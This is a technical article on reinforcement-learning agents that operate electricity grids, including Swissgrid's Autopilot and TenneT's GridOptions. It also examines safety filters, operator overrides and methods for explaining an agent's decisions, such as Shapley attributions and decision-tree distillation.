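In 2019, the French system operator RTE started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants submit agents that operate a simulated grid, mainly by rearranging its substations. Each simulated substation has two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to. When everything is connected to one busbar, the substation is a single node. Moving some connections to the other busbar splits it into two nodes, which changes the paths that power takes. This can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. The agent operates switches directly, without changing any controller's setpoint.

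Choosing an action is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with seven connections has 64 distinct arrangements, of which 55 are usable. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single substation in the larger contest grids can have more than 65,000.

Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, studied a small problem with 14 substations and 112 possible arrangements. Their method runs 20 episodes, trains a neural network to imitate the best five, and repeats. The agent trained on a single difficult week and acted only when a line exceeded 95% of its limit. It kept the grid running through 965 of 1,000 test weeks, compared with 297 when no action was taken.

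The figure of 965 includes every week that the agent solved in at least one attempt. Because the agent chooses partly at random, the team gave it at least 14 attempts at each week. Counting weeks this way is sensible for an adviser whose suggestions an operator will check, but an agent in autonomous mode gets only one attempt, so its success rate would be lower.

*RL2Grid*, by Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of three European system operators, sets standard tasks for comparing methods fairly. An agent must keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps. The reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and cost. The table shows the share of the month for which agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, kept the grid running on the easiest set of switching actions. Under one added rule, the agent does nothing while all lines are below 95% of their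 limits. Under the other, it uses those quiet periods to return substations to their normal arrangement, as human operators prefer.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | With the rule to do nothing | With the rule to restore substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, planned maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 buses, maintenance and surprise outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
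| 118 buses, maintenance, surprise outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Even the best agent on the larger grids lasted less than nine days. These are basic algorithms trained for at most 48 hours, so their results are a baseline for later methods rather than the most that learning can achieve. Still, the simple rules made a large difference. They also make the combined system easier to explain, because when a rule determines the action, the operator can read that rule.

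Splitting up the decision helps too. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Barbieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a project of the Dutch system operator TenneT and the University of Amsterdam that gives each region its own agent. Each agent proposes a change, and a coordinator picks one. The strongest design trains only the coordinator and finds the regional proposals by simulating every local option one step ahead.

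On the 14-bus grid without surprise outages, an agent using only one-step simulation survived 96% of the time. When an opponent disconnected lines for four hours at a time, it survived only 7.7% of the time. Trained coordinators did better because they had learned which immediate improvements led to trouble later. But the strongest design gave inconsistent results across ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Some runs produced far better agents than one-step simulation, while others got stuck at a lower level. A network company would therefore have to test the particular agent it intended to install, rather than rely on good results from others of the same design.

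This design gives an operator at least part of an explanation. A log can show each region's proposal, what the simulation predicted and which proposal the coordinator chose, but not why the coordinator preferred it, because a neural network makes that choice.

### Training against an opponent

The opponent in de Mol and colleagues' tests picks lines to disconnect at random from a short list. Suppose the list has four lines and a policy copes with the loss of any except the fourth. It succeeds against 75% of random outages, which may look good enough. An opponent that learns will disconnect the fourth line every time, so the success rate falls to zero and further training has to deal with that outage. Training against an opponent that learns in this way is called adversarial training. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists work on it for power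 systems from as early as 2021.

Researchers trained an attacker against several agents that had won RTE's contests, and it succeeded both with and without access to the agents' internal workings. They proposed adversarial training as the remedy. Marchesini and colleagues also want future benchmarks to include opponents designed for the agent under test, or to try each single outage, because random outages are a poor test of N-1 security.

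Adversarial training prepares an agent only for the attacks its opponent can make. If the opponent can disconnect lines but not falsify measurements, the agent learns nothing about false measurements. An agent prepared for the worst outage may also take costly precautions on ordinary days, and an operator would then need to know which outage the agent was guarding against.

### Checking an action before release

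Training does not guarantee that an agent's next action will be safe, so most practical designs add a safety filter that checks each action before it is carried out. In Grid Mind's original design, the agent suggests an action and its expected result, and operators verify the action first. Software can also check the action by simulating it on a grid model and rejecting it if it would break a limit. De Mol and colleagues note that the winning teams of 2019 and 2021 combined trained networks with simulation of candidate actions.

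A trained agent complements a filter by reducing the number of actions the filter has to test. A 36-bus grid in de Mol and colleagues' preliminary tests has 66,810 possible switching actions, and RL2Grid's 36-bus grids have 59 lines. Testing every action against the loss of every line would require about 3.9 million power-flow calculations, or nearly 11 hours at an assumed 10 milliseconds each. If the agent proposes one action, the filter runs only 59 calculations, which take about 0.6 seconds.

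The filter can approve an unsafe action if its model of the grid is inaccurate. Suppose an agent proposes to open a line, after which 900 MW has to flow over two parallel lines, A and B. Power divides roughly in inverse proportion to reactance, a line's opposition to alternating current. The model gives A 25 ohms and B 20 ohms, so the filter predicts 400 MW on A, which is 93% of A's 430 MW limit, and 500 MW on B. A filter that accepts anything below 95% would allow the action. But if A's true reactance is 20 ohms, each line carries 450 MW, which is 105% of A's limit.

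A stricter threshold of 90% would have stopped this action, though it would also stop many safe ones. Another precaution is to compare the prediction with the measurements after every action. If they differ by 50 MW on line A, the operator knows that the model is wrong before the agent relies on it again.

Shi and colleagues trained some agents with errors of up to 20% in the electrical properties of every line, then tested them on the correct model. On the 200-bus grid, the agents still corrected voltages quickly, although energy losses were sometimes higher. Many different setpoints can keep voltage in range, so this task leaves more room for error than managing a line close to its limit. If the filter uses the same model as the training simulator, it has the same errors and cannot detect them.

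A filter can also miss whatever its calculation leaves out. Subramanian and colleagues' simulator computes only the state the grid settles into, without checking N-1 security, voltage limits or the oscillations that switching may cause. Looking only one step ahead is also limited, as the survival rate of 7.7% showed.

Designers can try to build the limits into training instead. The algorithm then maximises

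expected reward − λ × (expected violations − permitted violations)

and raises the weight λ for as long as the agent breaks the limit too often. In *RL2Grid* this worked badly. Even on the 14-bus grid, the constrained agents performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones. For now, a separate filter looks like the better safeguard, and it produces something an operator can read, such as "rejected because line A would reach 105%". When it accepts an action, however, it explains only why the action seemed safe. The operator still doesn't know why the agent chose it over other safe actions.

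### Why the policy has no reason to report

Engineers specify a trained agent's goal through the reward they use during training. Unlike a rational agent, the trained agent does not store that goal as a statement, and its finished policy can run without the reward.

Some agents keep their estimates of future reward, but these are poor explanations. In the load-shedding example with a weight of 2, a value of −110 could mean a voltage shortfall of 30 units and 50 MW disconnected, or no shortfall and 110 MW disconnected. The difference matters a great deal to an operator, who cannot tell from the value alone which outcome the agent expects. Knowing the reward is not enough to work out the agent's choice either, because agents trained on the same reward can behave quite differently.

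The agent's choice depends on weights throughout its network. Subramanian and colleagues' small policy takes in 324 measurements, passes them through two layers of 300 units and produces a probability for each of 112 substation arrangements. This takes 324 × 300 + 300 × 300 + 300 × 112 = 220,800 weights. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. In this test grid, every overload in the normal arrangement was on the same line, so an engineer can reasonably guess that the agent switches substations to relieve that line. But no single weight represents that aim, and removing any one weight would not stop the agent from acting on it.

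Chance may also affect which action the agent chooses. If it gives two arrangements probabilities of 52% and 47% and picks at random according to these probabilities, it will choose the second almost half the time in exactly the same situation. An honest explanation of the choice would have to mention that it was partly random.

It is easy to give a satisfying but false explanation of an agent's action. In Thayer and Overbye's first test, the agent was applying one of two fixed sets of setpoints to all 5,000 cases, but someone could have explained each action convincingly by pointing to the bus with the highest voltage. Thayer and Overbye discovered what the agent was doing by examining its actions across the whole test, which an operator with a single action to judge, and perhaps a minute to judge it, cannot do.

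## Where do such agents already act or advise in control rooms?

Since spring 2025, Swissgrid has let software call up balancing power without waiting for an operator's approval. Most other agents used in control rooms have only given advice, as ARCHON did at Iberdrola in the 1990s. Much of what companies and laboratories announce is still a trial or a plan. Daily use is a harder test than a trial, because operators can try out a prototype at a quiet time but have to deal with the mistakes of an agent in service.

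### How a Swiss adviser became an autopilot

When generation and consumption in Switzerland differ, someone has to decide how much mFRR to call and how much to leave to aFRR. The decision depends on a forecast because Swissgrid sends the mFRR signal at least 2.5 minutes before power stations start to change their output, and they then have 10 minutes to reach the full amount. mFRR is cheaper on average, and Swissgrid uses it first to keep aFRR for critical situations, according to the company's web page about the project, *Optimizer Autopilot*.

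The Optimizer Autopilot now makes most of the decisions about activating the manual reserve. A machine-learning model forecasts the imbalance up to 120 minutes ahead. An optimisation program then decides how much reserve to activate, weighing price, system stability and the risk that the forecast is wrong. The Autopilot leaves the aFRR controller in place but changes how much it has to correct. Governors and the aFRR controller still make all the fast corrections, so Swissgrid's job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) exaggerates when it says the agent autonomously secures the stability of the Swiss grid.

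The project grew out of several master's theses. A trial began in November 2023, and from May 2024 operators could use the Optimizer as an adviser. They had activated this reserve for decades and were sceptical. Swissgrid quotes them asking, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" They hardly used the tool, partly because it took up too much of their time. The company brought interns into the control centre to help, which raised usage. The teams involved then decided at a joint meeting to try automation. Work on the Autopilot started in January 2025, and it went live that May, or in April according to a later Swissgrid document.

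An adviser takes up operators' time when they have the least of it, and the Autopilot removed that demand. Swissgrid's account mentions open discussions, management attention and a common goal, but it doesn't attribute the operators' acceptance to better explanations or make clear how far they accepted the Autopilot. Operators can ignore an adviser they distrust, so their use of it is some evidence of trust. High use of an autopilot is much weaker evidence, because the software acts whether or not they agree with it.

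### Results and counter-activations

In the talk "Optimizer under Stress" at Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), the developers Abou-Najm and Tran reported that the Autopilot was making 96% of activations. Its forecasts missed the actual imbalance by 51 MW on average, compared with 81 MW for the operators'. Swissgrid projected annual costs of €198 million with the Autopilot and €256 million with operators making the decisions.

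The agent had been live for only about six months, so Swissgrid must have extrapolated to a full year, but its presentation doesn't include the method. The projection is uncertain because solar power makes Swiss imbalances vary a lot with the season. The company's accounts also suggest savings. Swissgrid (2026) reports that procurement costs, excluding some items, fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. It attributes the fall mainly to the Autopilot and better procurement processes, without separating their effects. In its annual report, Swissgrid puts the Autopilot's savings at tens of millions of francs.

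The Autopilot used 28% less aFRR than the operators had, but counter-activations, in which one reserve raises output while another lowers it, increased by about 10%. The developers accept this increase because the plan, though riskier, costs less overall.

An invented example shows why both can be true. The forecast is a shortage of 200 MW for the next hour, but the actual shortage is equally likely to be 150 or 250 MW. mFRR costs €150 per megawatt-hour, and extra output from aFRR costs €300. If there is too much power, Swissgrid pays aFRR plants €50 per megawatt-hour to produce less.

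| Decision | Cost if the shortage is 150 MW | Cost if it is 250 MW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 200 MW of mFRR | €32,500 | €45,000 | €38,750 |
| Call 100 MW of mFRR | €30,000 | €60,000 | €45,000 |

Calling 200 MW is cheaper on average, but when the shortage turns out to be 150 MW, the operator sees some plants raise output by 200 MW while others lower theirs by 50 MW. The cautious decision would have saved €2,500. Without an explanation, calling 200 MW looks like a mistake. Giving only the forecast would make it look worse, because the forecast was wrong. The operator also needs to know how large an error the agent allowed for and what calling too little would have cost.

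### Traders who react to the same imbalance

The talk took its title from a change in market rules that was due in January 2026. Swiss electricity companies and traders belong to balance groups, each of which must match the power it buys or produces to the power it sells or uses. Until the end of 2025, a group paid a penalty for any mismatch, even one that reduced the national imbalance. Under the new rules, a group with surplus power earns money when the country is short. Traders may deliberately hold a mismatch of up to 50 MW.

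This means traders may correct the same imbalance as the Autopilot. Suppose the Autopilot forecasts a shortage of 200 MW and calls 200 MW of mFRR. Four traders notice the same shortage, and each buys an extra 50 MW. The country then has a 200 MW surplus, which aFRR has to remove. Hines and Talukdar's agents had the same problem when each disconnected customers to relieve one overloaded line, but those agents could exchange plans. The Autopilot's forecasting model had learned from two years of data under the old rules and could not anticipate how the traders would react.

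The rules have helped the grid so far. *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026) reports 10 imbalances above 500 MW in the first four months of 2026, down from 179 in the same months of 2025. About three quarters of the traders' volume helped reduce the imbalance. Balancing costs fell by up to 75% from a year earlier, so it is now hard to tell how much the Autopilot is saving.

The remaining imbalance is harder to forecast. It now switches between shortage and surplus 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7. Its autocorrelation, which measures how well earlier values predict later ones, dropped from 0.85 to 0.72. Every week, traders' positions add up to unpredictable imbalances of more than 150 MW. In one example, they made an existing imbalance worse and all the aFRR was in use, so an agent meant to save it for critical situations had none left.

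In November 2025 the developers planned to combine the old forecasting model with one trained on recent data, using a third model to weight the two. By June 2026, Swissgrid had automated the choice of the most accurate model and developed one that could specialise in particular data. It had also changed the optimisation to avoid plans that might need large corrections from aFRR. It still wants data on the traders' positions. These changes probably improve the forecasts, but they make the agent harder to explain. If the software changes models, operators may have to relearn when to distrust its forecasts.

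### What Swissgrid's operators can see

Swissgrid gives its operators a weekly newsletter on the Autopilot agent's performance, dashboards with essential real-time information, joint training and direct contact with the developers. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the Autopilot's results. Swissgrid's preparations for the new market rules also included monitoring and alarms.

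Its public documents on the Autopilot don't describe any reasons given for individual activations, what triggers an alarm, or how an operator stops the agent. Operators may well have all of this, and the 4% of activations that the Autopilot did not make suggest that they can still activate reserve themselves. But although the Autopilot is the best-documented autonomous agent in a European control room, outsiders cannot learn whether it explains its decisions or how well any explanations work.

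A useful message should be fairly easy to produce because the design separates forecasting from optimisation. For the invented case above, it could read "calling 200 MW of mFRR for the next hour; forecast shortage 200 MW, usual error 50 MW; waiting for aFRR would cost about twice as much". The software must already have these numbers to make its choice. Explaining why the forecast is 200 MW rather than 100 would be harder, since that figure comes from a machine-learning model. A weekly newsletter can teach operators how the agent tends to act, but it arrives too late to help them decide whether to override a call.

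### A shortlist for tomorrow

TenneT, the Dutch system operator, has been more cautious with its GridOptions tool, which recommends ways to rearrange substations and leaves the choice to control-room operators (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). The first version covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where land is cheap and developers want to connect many solar parks. Operators check in the evening whether the next day's flows will stay within limits, so they can wait about an hour for the tool's advice.

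The tool takes the grid model and the forecasts of generation and consumption for the next day. It first calculates the load on every line for every permitted arrangement of the substations, at every step of the day, in normal operation and after each single failure. It can do this because the calculation is a fast approximation that leaves out voltage and reactive power. The tool skips arrangements in which one failure would cut off part of the grid, or in which more than three substations are split. Of the rest, it gives priority to those that stay within limits for many hours.

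It then links the arrangements into strategies for the whole day. It scores each strategy on five measures: line loading in normal operation, line loading after a failure, the number of split substations, how often someone has to switch, and how much switching each occasion requires. An algorithm finds the sequence with the lowest total, which depends on the weight each measure gets.

In a simplified, invented example, the highest line loading after a failure is:

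| Arrangement | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substation split | 80% | 115% | 85% |
| One substation split | 90% | 95% | 95% |

The substation has to be split at midday. If operators split it only then, they switch twice and the three loadings add up to 260 points. If it stays split all day, the loadings add up to 280 points, with no switching during the day. Switching twice is therefore better if each switch counts as 5 points (270 against 280), but worse if each counts as 20 (300 against 280).

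GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best strategies for each, so no one has to settle on a single set. This produces far too many strategies, so the tool groups those that use the same substations and picks a few from every group, including the best for each kind of cost. It then checks the remaining strategies, roughly 20 to 30, with the full calculation program that TenneT's operators already use.

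The operator sees a table with a few rows for each strategy. For every step of the day, it shows the highest line loading with and without a failure, the number of substations that have to change, and the number that are split. Yellow and red mark high loading. The operator can open the detailed results for any hour, look at the switches in each substation, and see which ones cannot be operated remotely. For comparison, the operator also sees the strategy with no split substations, which operators prefer whenever it is feasible. This answers many "why not?" questions in advance. For example, an operator who would rather leave the grid alone can see at which hours a line would be overloaded after a failure.

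In TenneT's first deployment, simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. TenneT ran the full search for strategies offline on past days, discussed the results with operators and gave them a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month. Each evening the tool only recalculated how the listed strategies would perform the next day. The full search took too long to run every evening, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar strategies every day before they could safely use them.

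Using a shortlist loses some of the benefit of searching, because the best strategy for an unusual day may not be on it. But most of the explaining happens in advance, so in the evening operators only have to compare options they already know. The approach would also suit faster decisions if the agent chose only from plans its operators had studied. It still needs good forecasts, and the first version doesn't optimise voltage or check whether the grid stays stable during switching.

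### Topology optimisers elsewhere

Other companies are working on similar tools. The British system operator NESO surveyed them in 2025 with the help of the consultancy EY, EPRI and Imperial College London. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* found topology optimisers partly developed and operating at 13 transmission companies, but it describes current tools as confined to test environments or limited support for control rooms. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators, so the people who switch the lines may never use the software.

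NESO found no tool that deals with overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Most tools use the same fast approximation as GridOptions and run a full calculation at the end. Developers have put little work into displays for control rooms. They also have not fully connected the tools to the systems operators use to monitor and switch the grid, so someone has to maintain a second grid model. If the two models differ, the tool may recommend relieving a line that looks fine on the operator's screen.

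The survey also warns that the best set of switching actions works only as a whole, and any explanation of a switching plan should include this warning. If a plan opens two lines and splits a substation, an operator who opens the lines without splitting the substation may make the overload worse. A tool that gives a separate reason for each step could encourage operators to carry out only some of them, so it should mark the steps that depend on one another.

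The evidence on savings is mixed. NESO cites a North American case in which one tool saved $100 million in congestion costs. For Britain, it estimates that considering two or three switching actions at a time could save 1 to 3% of balancing costs, or up to about £75 million a year. The low end would be about £25 million, based on the £2,506 million Britain spent on balancing in 2023/24. NESO expects full automation to cost £50 million to £100 million over several years.

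NESO reports that operators don't mind AI-based tools that help with their tasks, contrary to what many people assume. The Swiss experience is consistent with this, because the adviser that Swissgrid's operators neglected gave them more to do.

### American projects

California's system operator uses an assistant for planned outages. The vendor, OATI, says the assistant reads outage notes, applies operating procedures and draws on 30 years of grid data. By OATI's figures, it has cut the daily work from six hours to 30 minutes, while people still make all critical decisions. These figures don't measure how often the assistant misses a conflict between two outages.

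The largest American plans are part of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to science, energy and national security. PNNL (2026) describes a proposed national AI platform that would support grid operators in real time. The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads the work, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads. They intend to train the platform's model on grid control data, past disturbances and stress tests, and operators will then test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions. PNNL gives three hours to review market data as an example of a tight deadline, which is far longer than operators had in any of the blackouts described above. Argonne is also developing GridMind, a language-model assistant unrelated to the similarly named voltage agent Grid Mind.

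In July 2026, the Department of Energy named 278 Genesis Mission projects across all fields, subject to negotiations over each award (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). One is a tool that helps planners work through scenarios (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). Another, at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, concerns real-time AI for Alaska's utilities, according to the laboratory NLR.

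A larger award followed in September. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces three years of work on a model that can simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, mainly to plan for new loads such as factories and data centres. The partners include network companies such as Con Edison and the New York system operator. A model this fast could later help an agent check its actions before taking them, but for now Genesis mostly funds research and planning tools.

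### Speed, displays and overrides

The table compares the systems that have reached operators or the teams who support them.

| System | Who acts | How fast | What the operator sees | How to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer Autopilot, Switzerland | The agent, in 96% of activations | Forecasts up to 120 minutes ahead; mFRR in full 12.5 minutes after the signal | Dashboards; no public description of reasons for single calls | No public description |
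| GridOptions, Netherlands | The operator | About an hour allowed, the evening before | Line loading and switching for each strategy | Choose another strategy or none |
| Topology optimisers in NESO's survey | The operator, usually advised by a support team | 2 to 15 minutes per calculation on very large grids | Often only a basic display | Ignore the advice |
| Outage assistant, California | The operator | 30 minutes for a day's outages | Results of its outage analysis | Decide differently |

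Operators can easily override an adviser, but overriding the Autopilot depends on timing. The earlier time budget allowed 115 seconds for everything from computing an explanation to acting on it. Power stations receive an mFRR signal at least 150 seconds before they start to change their output. An operator who got a short reason together with the signal could therefore object with 35 seconds to spare, if Swissgrid's system allows operators to withdraw a call at that stage. If it doesn't, they would have to call reserve in the opposite direction or leave the correction to aFRR, the reserve the Autopilot is supposed to protect.

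## How can the reasons of a trained agent be worked out in time?

Because a trained agent has no log of goals and plans, other software has to work out its reasons from what it observed, what it did and how it would act in other situations. The time budget given earlier allows 10 seconds for choosing an action and explaining it, and several methods are fast enough, at least on small grids. Making sure the explanation is right is harder. An explanation that points to a measurement the agent ignored does more harm than good, even if it arrives within a second.

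### Dividing a decision among the inputs

An attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for a decision. The usual way to calculate these shares is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each gets a third of the credit when a vote passes. A party's share is the average change in the result when it joins a coalition, calculated over every possible order in which the parties could join.

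For an agent, the inputs take the place of the parties. The result is the agent's output, for example the probability it gives to an action. The share of input i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the output when the software has only the inputs in S.

Suppose an agent may disconnect customers, and it observes the voltage at a substation and how long that voltage has been low. With neither input known, its probability of disconnecting is 0.10. It is 0.50 with the voltage reading alone, 0.20 with the duration alone and 0.80 with both. Two inputs can join in two orders:

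| Order | Change when the voltage joins | Change when the duration joins |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Duration first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (the share) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The shares add up to 0.70, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.80. But they don't show that the duration matters mainly in combination with the voltage, which an operator might want to know. The duration adds 0.30 when the voltage is known to be low and only 0.10 otherwise.

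The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total change, inputs with equal effects must get equal shares, and an input with no effect must get nothing. The shares for a weighted sum of two outputs must also be the same weighted sum of the shares for each output. These conditions make the division fair, but they don't specify which output to divide.

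That choice matters for agents that estimate the future reward of each action. Suppose such an agent normally estimates 90 for waiting and 80 for disconnecting customers, and a low voltage reading reduces both estimates by 50. The reading has a share of −50 in the estimate for waiting, but the agent would have waited with or without it. Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier work on trained agents, including Zhang's, for this kind of confusion between the agent's choice, the outcome of that choice, and the agent's prediction of that outcome.

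Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, calculated each input's share in the decisions of a simulated agent that disconnects load when voltage is too low. They used Deep-SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by tracing differences in the output back through the neural network. The shares covered both single decisions and the agent's general behaviour. According to a review by Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, the raw shares were hard to understand, and converting them into probabilities made them clearer. The study was an early demonstration that engineers can calculate attributions for a grid agent. *XRL-LLM* (2026), a later study of voltage control, points out that it did not check the shares against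 a physical simulation.

### How long the shares take to compute

Each input can be known or unknown, so two inputs have only four combinations. The agent in *XRL-LLM* has 37 inputs and more than 137 billion combinations, so the software tries a sample of 80 for each explanation. The resulting shares are estimates, and a second run with a different sample can give slightly different ones.

*Data-driven active corrective control in power systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed timings for a grid agent. Most of the group work for State Grid's company in Hubei, China. Their agent relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 36-bus grid by redispatch. A standard program for Shapley values took 11,592 seconds, more than three hours. Deep-SHAP took 23 seconds, which is 504 times faster.

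However, the standard program explained all 153 possible actions in 300 cases, whereas Deep-SHAP explained only the chosen action in 50 cases. Per case and action, that is about 0.25 seconds for the standard program and 0.46 seconds for Deep-SHAP. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Deep-SHAP itself is faster, and most of the time saved may come from leaving out actions the agent did not take. Leaving them out is still sensible, because an operator rarely needs explanations of the other 152 actions. Deep-SHAP's half a second per decision also fits easily within the 10 seconds.

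Li and colleagues then compared the five most important inputs under each method in 100 cases. On average 82.4% matched, but in the worst case only two of the five did. Both methods approximate the same quantity, so a good match would not prove that either list describes what drove the agent.

In one of their test cases, a fault overloaded line 13. That line and line 11, which was at 97% of its limit, received large shares. So did generator 16, which was producing nothing, and generator 19, which was at its maximum of 400 MW. An operator would see the overloaded line on the display anyway. The generators are more interesting because their limits may have ruled out other remedies, but a share cannot show that. Li and colleagues warn that the shares do not establish causes and that operators should check them against their own knowledge.

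### Missing values, baselines and correlated measurements

A neural network needs a value for every input, so the software cannot leave one out. To find the output when the voltage is "unknown", it fills in voltages from other situations and averages the resulting outputs. These situations form the baseline, and the shares depend on which ones are used.

The numbers in the table above use ordinary operation as the baseline. If engineers instead use moments when the voltage has just fallen to its present level, the output with neither input known is 0.50. Adding the voltage reading changes nothing, because the baseline already has the same voltage, while adding the duration raises the output to 0.80. The voltage now gets a share of 0 and the duration 0.30, although the agent and its decision are the same. The original shares explain why the agent disconnected customers when it would not do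 so on an ordinary afternoon, while the new ones explain why it did so now and not when the voltage first fell. Operators can make sense of the shares only if the display states which baseline was used.

Correlated measurements cause a different problem. Suppose sensors A and B are at neighbouring substations and nearly always read the same, and the agent uses only A. Its output is 0.80 when A is low and 0.10 on average. If the software fills in A with values that fit B's reading, B predicts the output about as well as A does, so each sensor is credited with 0.35, half of the 0.70 difference. An operator who doubts sensor B might then distrust the decision, although B had no effect on it.

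The software can avoid this by filling in each input independently, which gives A 0.70 and B zero. But it then creates combinations that no real grid could produce, such as 0.88 per unit at one substation and 1.02 at the other end of a short line. The agent's training included no such states, so its output for them may be meaningless, and the shares can be wrong for that reason instead.

*Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment* (Sadric, Pütz and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows how correlation can affect an explanation even when the method works as intended. It examines graph neural networks, whose calculations follow the connections of the grid. These networks predict quantities such as stability and take no actions, so the results apply to agents only indirectly.

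The group began with a problem whose answer is known. They trained a network to predict the active power at each bus of a 39-bus grid. The power-flow equation for active power includes the voltages and voltage angles at the bus and its direct neighbours, but not reactive power. The group also added a dummy input by randomly shuffling reactive-power values. To explain the network's predictions, they used integrated gradients, a fast method that gradually moves the inputs from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the effect of each.

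At a single bus, the explanation matched the physics. The voltage angle got the largest share, the dummy feature got none, and only the bus and its neighbours contributed. When the shares were averaged over all buses, however, reactive power had the largest. Reactive power has a correlation of 0.72 with active power, and the neural network had apparently learned to use it as a shortcut. The explanation could therefore be right about the neural network and still mislead an operator who took it as a description of the grid.

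In the main test, on 1,000 synthetic grids, the network predicted how likely a grid was to stay within limits after a fault. The explanations showed that it relied mostly on whether a bus had a load or an inverter, the device that connects solar panels, wind turbines or batteries to the grid. The group checked this by giving networks only some of the inputs. The type of bus alone accounted for about 90% of the variation in stability, and the continuous measurements alone for about 2%. Engineers who found the same pattern in an agent would learn that it hardly responds to the actual flows. They would need to know that before installing it, when they have days to run the check.

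### Testing an explanation against the agent

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. One test is to change an input that the explanation names and see whether the agent still chooses the same action. *XRL-LLM* applies this test to an agent that switches capacitors and tap-changers on a simulated 33-bus distribution network. When the explanation names the voltage at a bus, the software avoids creating an impossible state by adjusting the load there to bring the voltage closer to normal and recalculating the whole power flow. It then gives the new state to the agent.

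Correcting the three inputs ranked most important, one at a time, changed the agent's action in 52% of cases under light load and 81% under critical load. *XRL-LLM* attributes the lower figure to mild voltage problems spread over many buses, with no single bus deciding the action.

In a separate comparison, Shapley shares scored 0.65 overall. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the agent's outputs around the present situation, scored 0.53. Gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input, scored 0.46. The evaluation used only 30 scenarios, so small differences mean little. More fundamentally, changing the load at one bus changes voltages elsewhere, so the agent might have switched to another action even if the software had picked the bus at random. A comparison with random buses would show how much of the 81% is due to the explanation.

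The opposite error is possible too. If voltage is low at two substations and either low reading is enough to make the agent connect a capacitor, correcting only one leaves the action unchanged. The test would then wrongly count both readings as unimportant unless it also corrected them together.

Despite these weaknesses, the test is fast enough to run before the operator sees an explanation. If each power-flow calculation takes 10 milliseconds, as assumed earlier, checking three inputs separately and all together takes about 0.04 seconds, plus the agent's response time. The software could then leave out any input that made no difference, or warn that no single measurement explains the action.

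### Copying the agent with a decision tree

Engineers can also replace the neural network with a decision tree, which people can read. They run the agent in a simulator, record each situation and the action the agent chose, and train the tree to predict the action from the situation. Each path through the tree is a series of tests, such as whether a line is above 90% of its limit, that ends in an action. The path followed in a given situation gives a rule for the decision.

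Ordinary decision trees test one measurement at a time, so they represent some grid limits poorly. Suppose an agent acts when the combined flow on two parallel lines exceeds 900 MW. An ordinary tree needs many steps to approximate this rule, such as testing whether line A is above 500 MW and, if so, whether line B is above 400 MW. An oblique tree can test the sum in one step. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) gives this limitation of ordinary trees as a reason for using oblique ones. It also keeps the number of measurements in each test small, which helps readability, since a weighted sum of 30 voltages would be hardly easier to read than a neural network.

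Dai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extracted an oblique decision tree from an agent that disconnects load when voltage is low. They report that the tree controlled the grid better than the original agent did, and better than both an ordinary tree and an earlier type of oblique tree. A related patent application, Wuhan University's *Deep reinforcement learning emergency control strategy extraction method for power system* (2022), uses separate measures for how often the tree copies the agent, how well it controls the grid and how complex it is. A tree can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

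Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) provide figures for all three in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. They trained an agent to choose among 219 switching actions on a 14-bus grid, then recorded what it did whenever a line exceeded 85% of its limit. A decision tree built from these records has 100 endpoints. It matched the agent's first choice in 78.3% of test cases and one of the agent's top three in almost all the others. They then ran the controllers through 100 simulated periods of three weeks each.

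| Controller | Average survival | Periods completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 5.5 days | 3 |
| Original agent | 13.5 days | 37 |
| Decision tree | 16.4 days | 59 |

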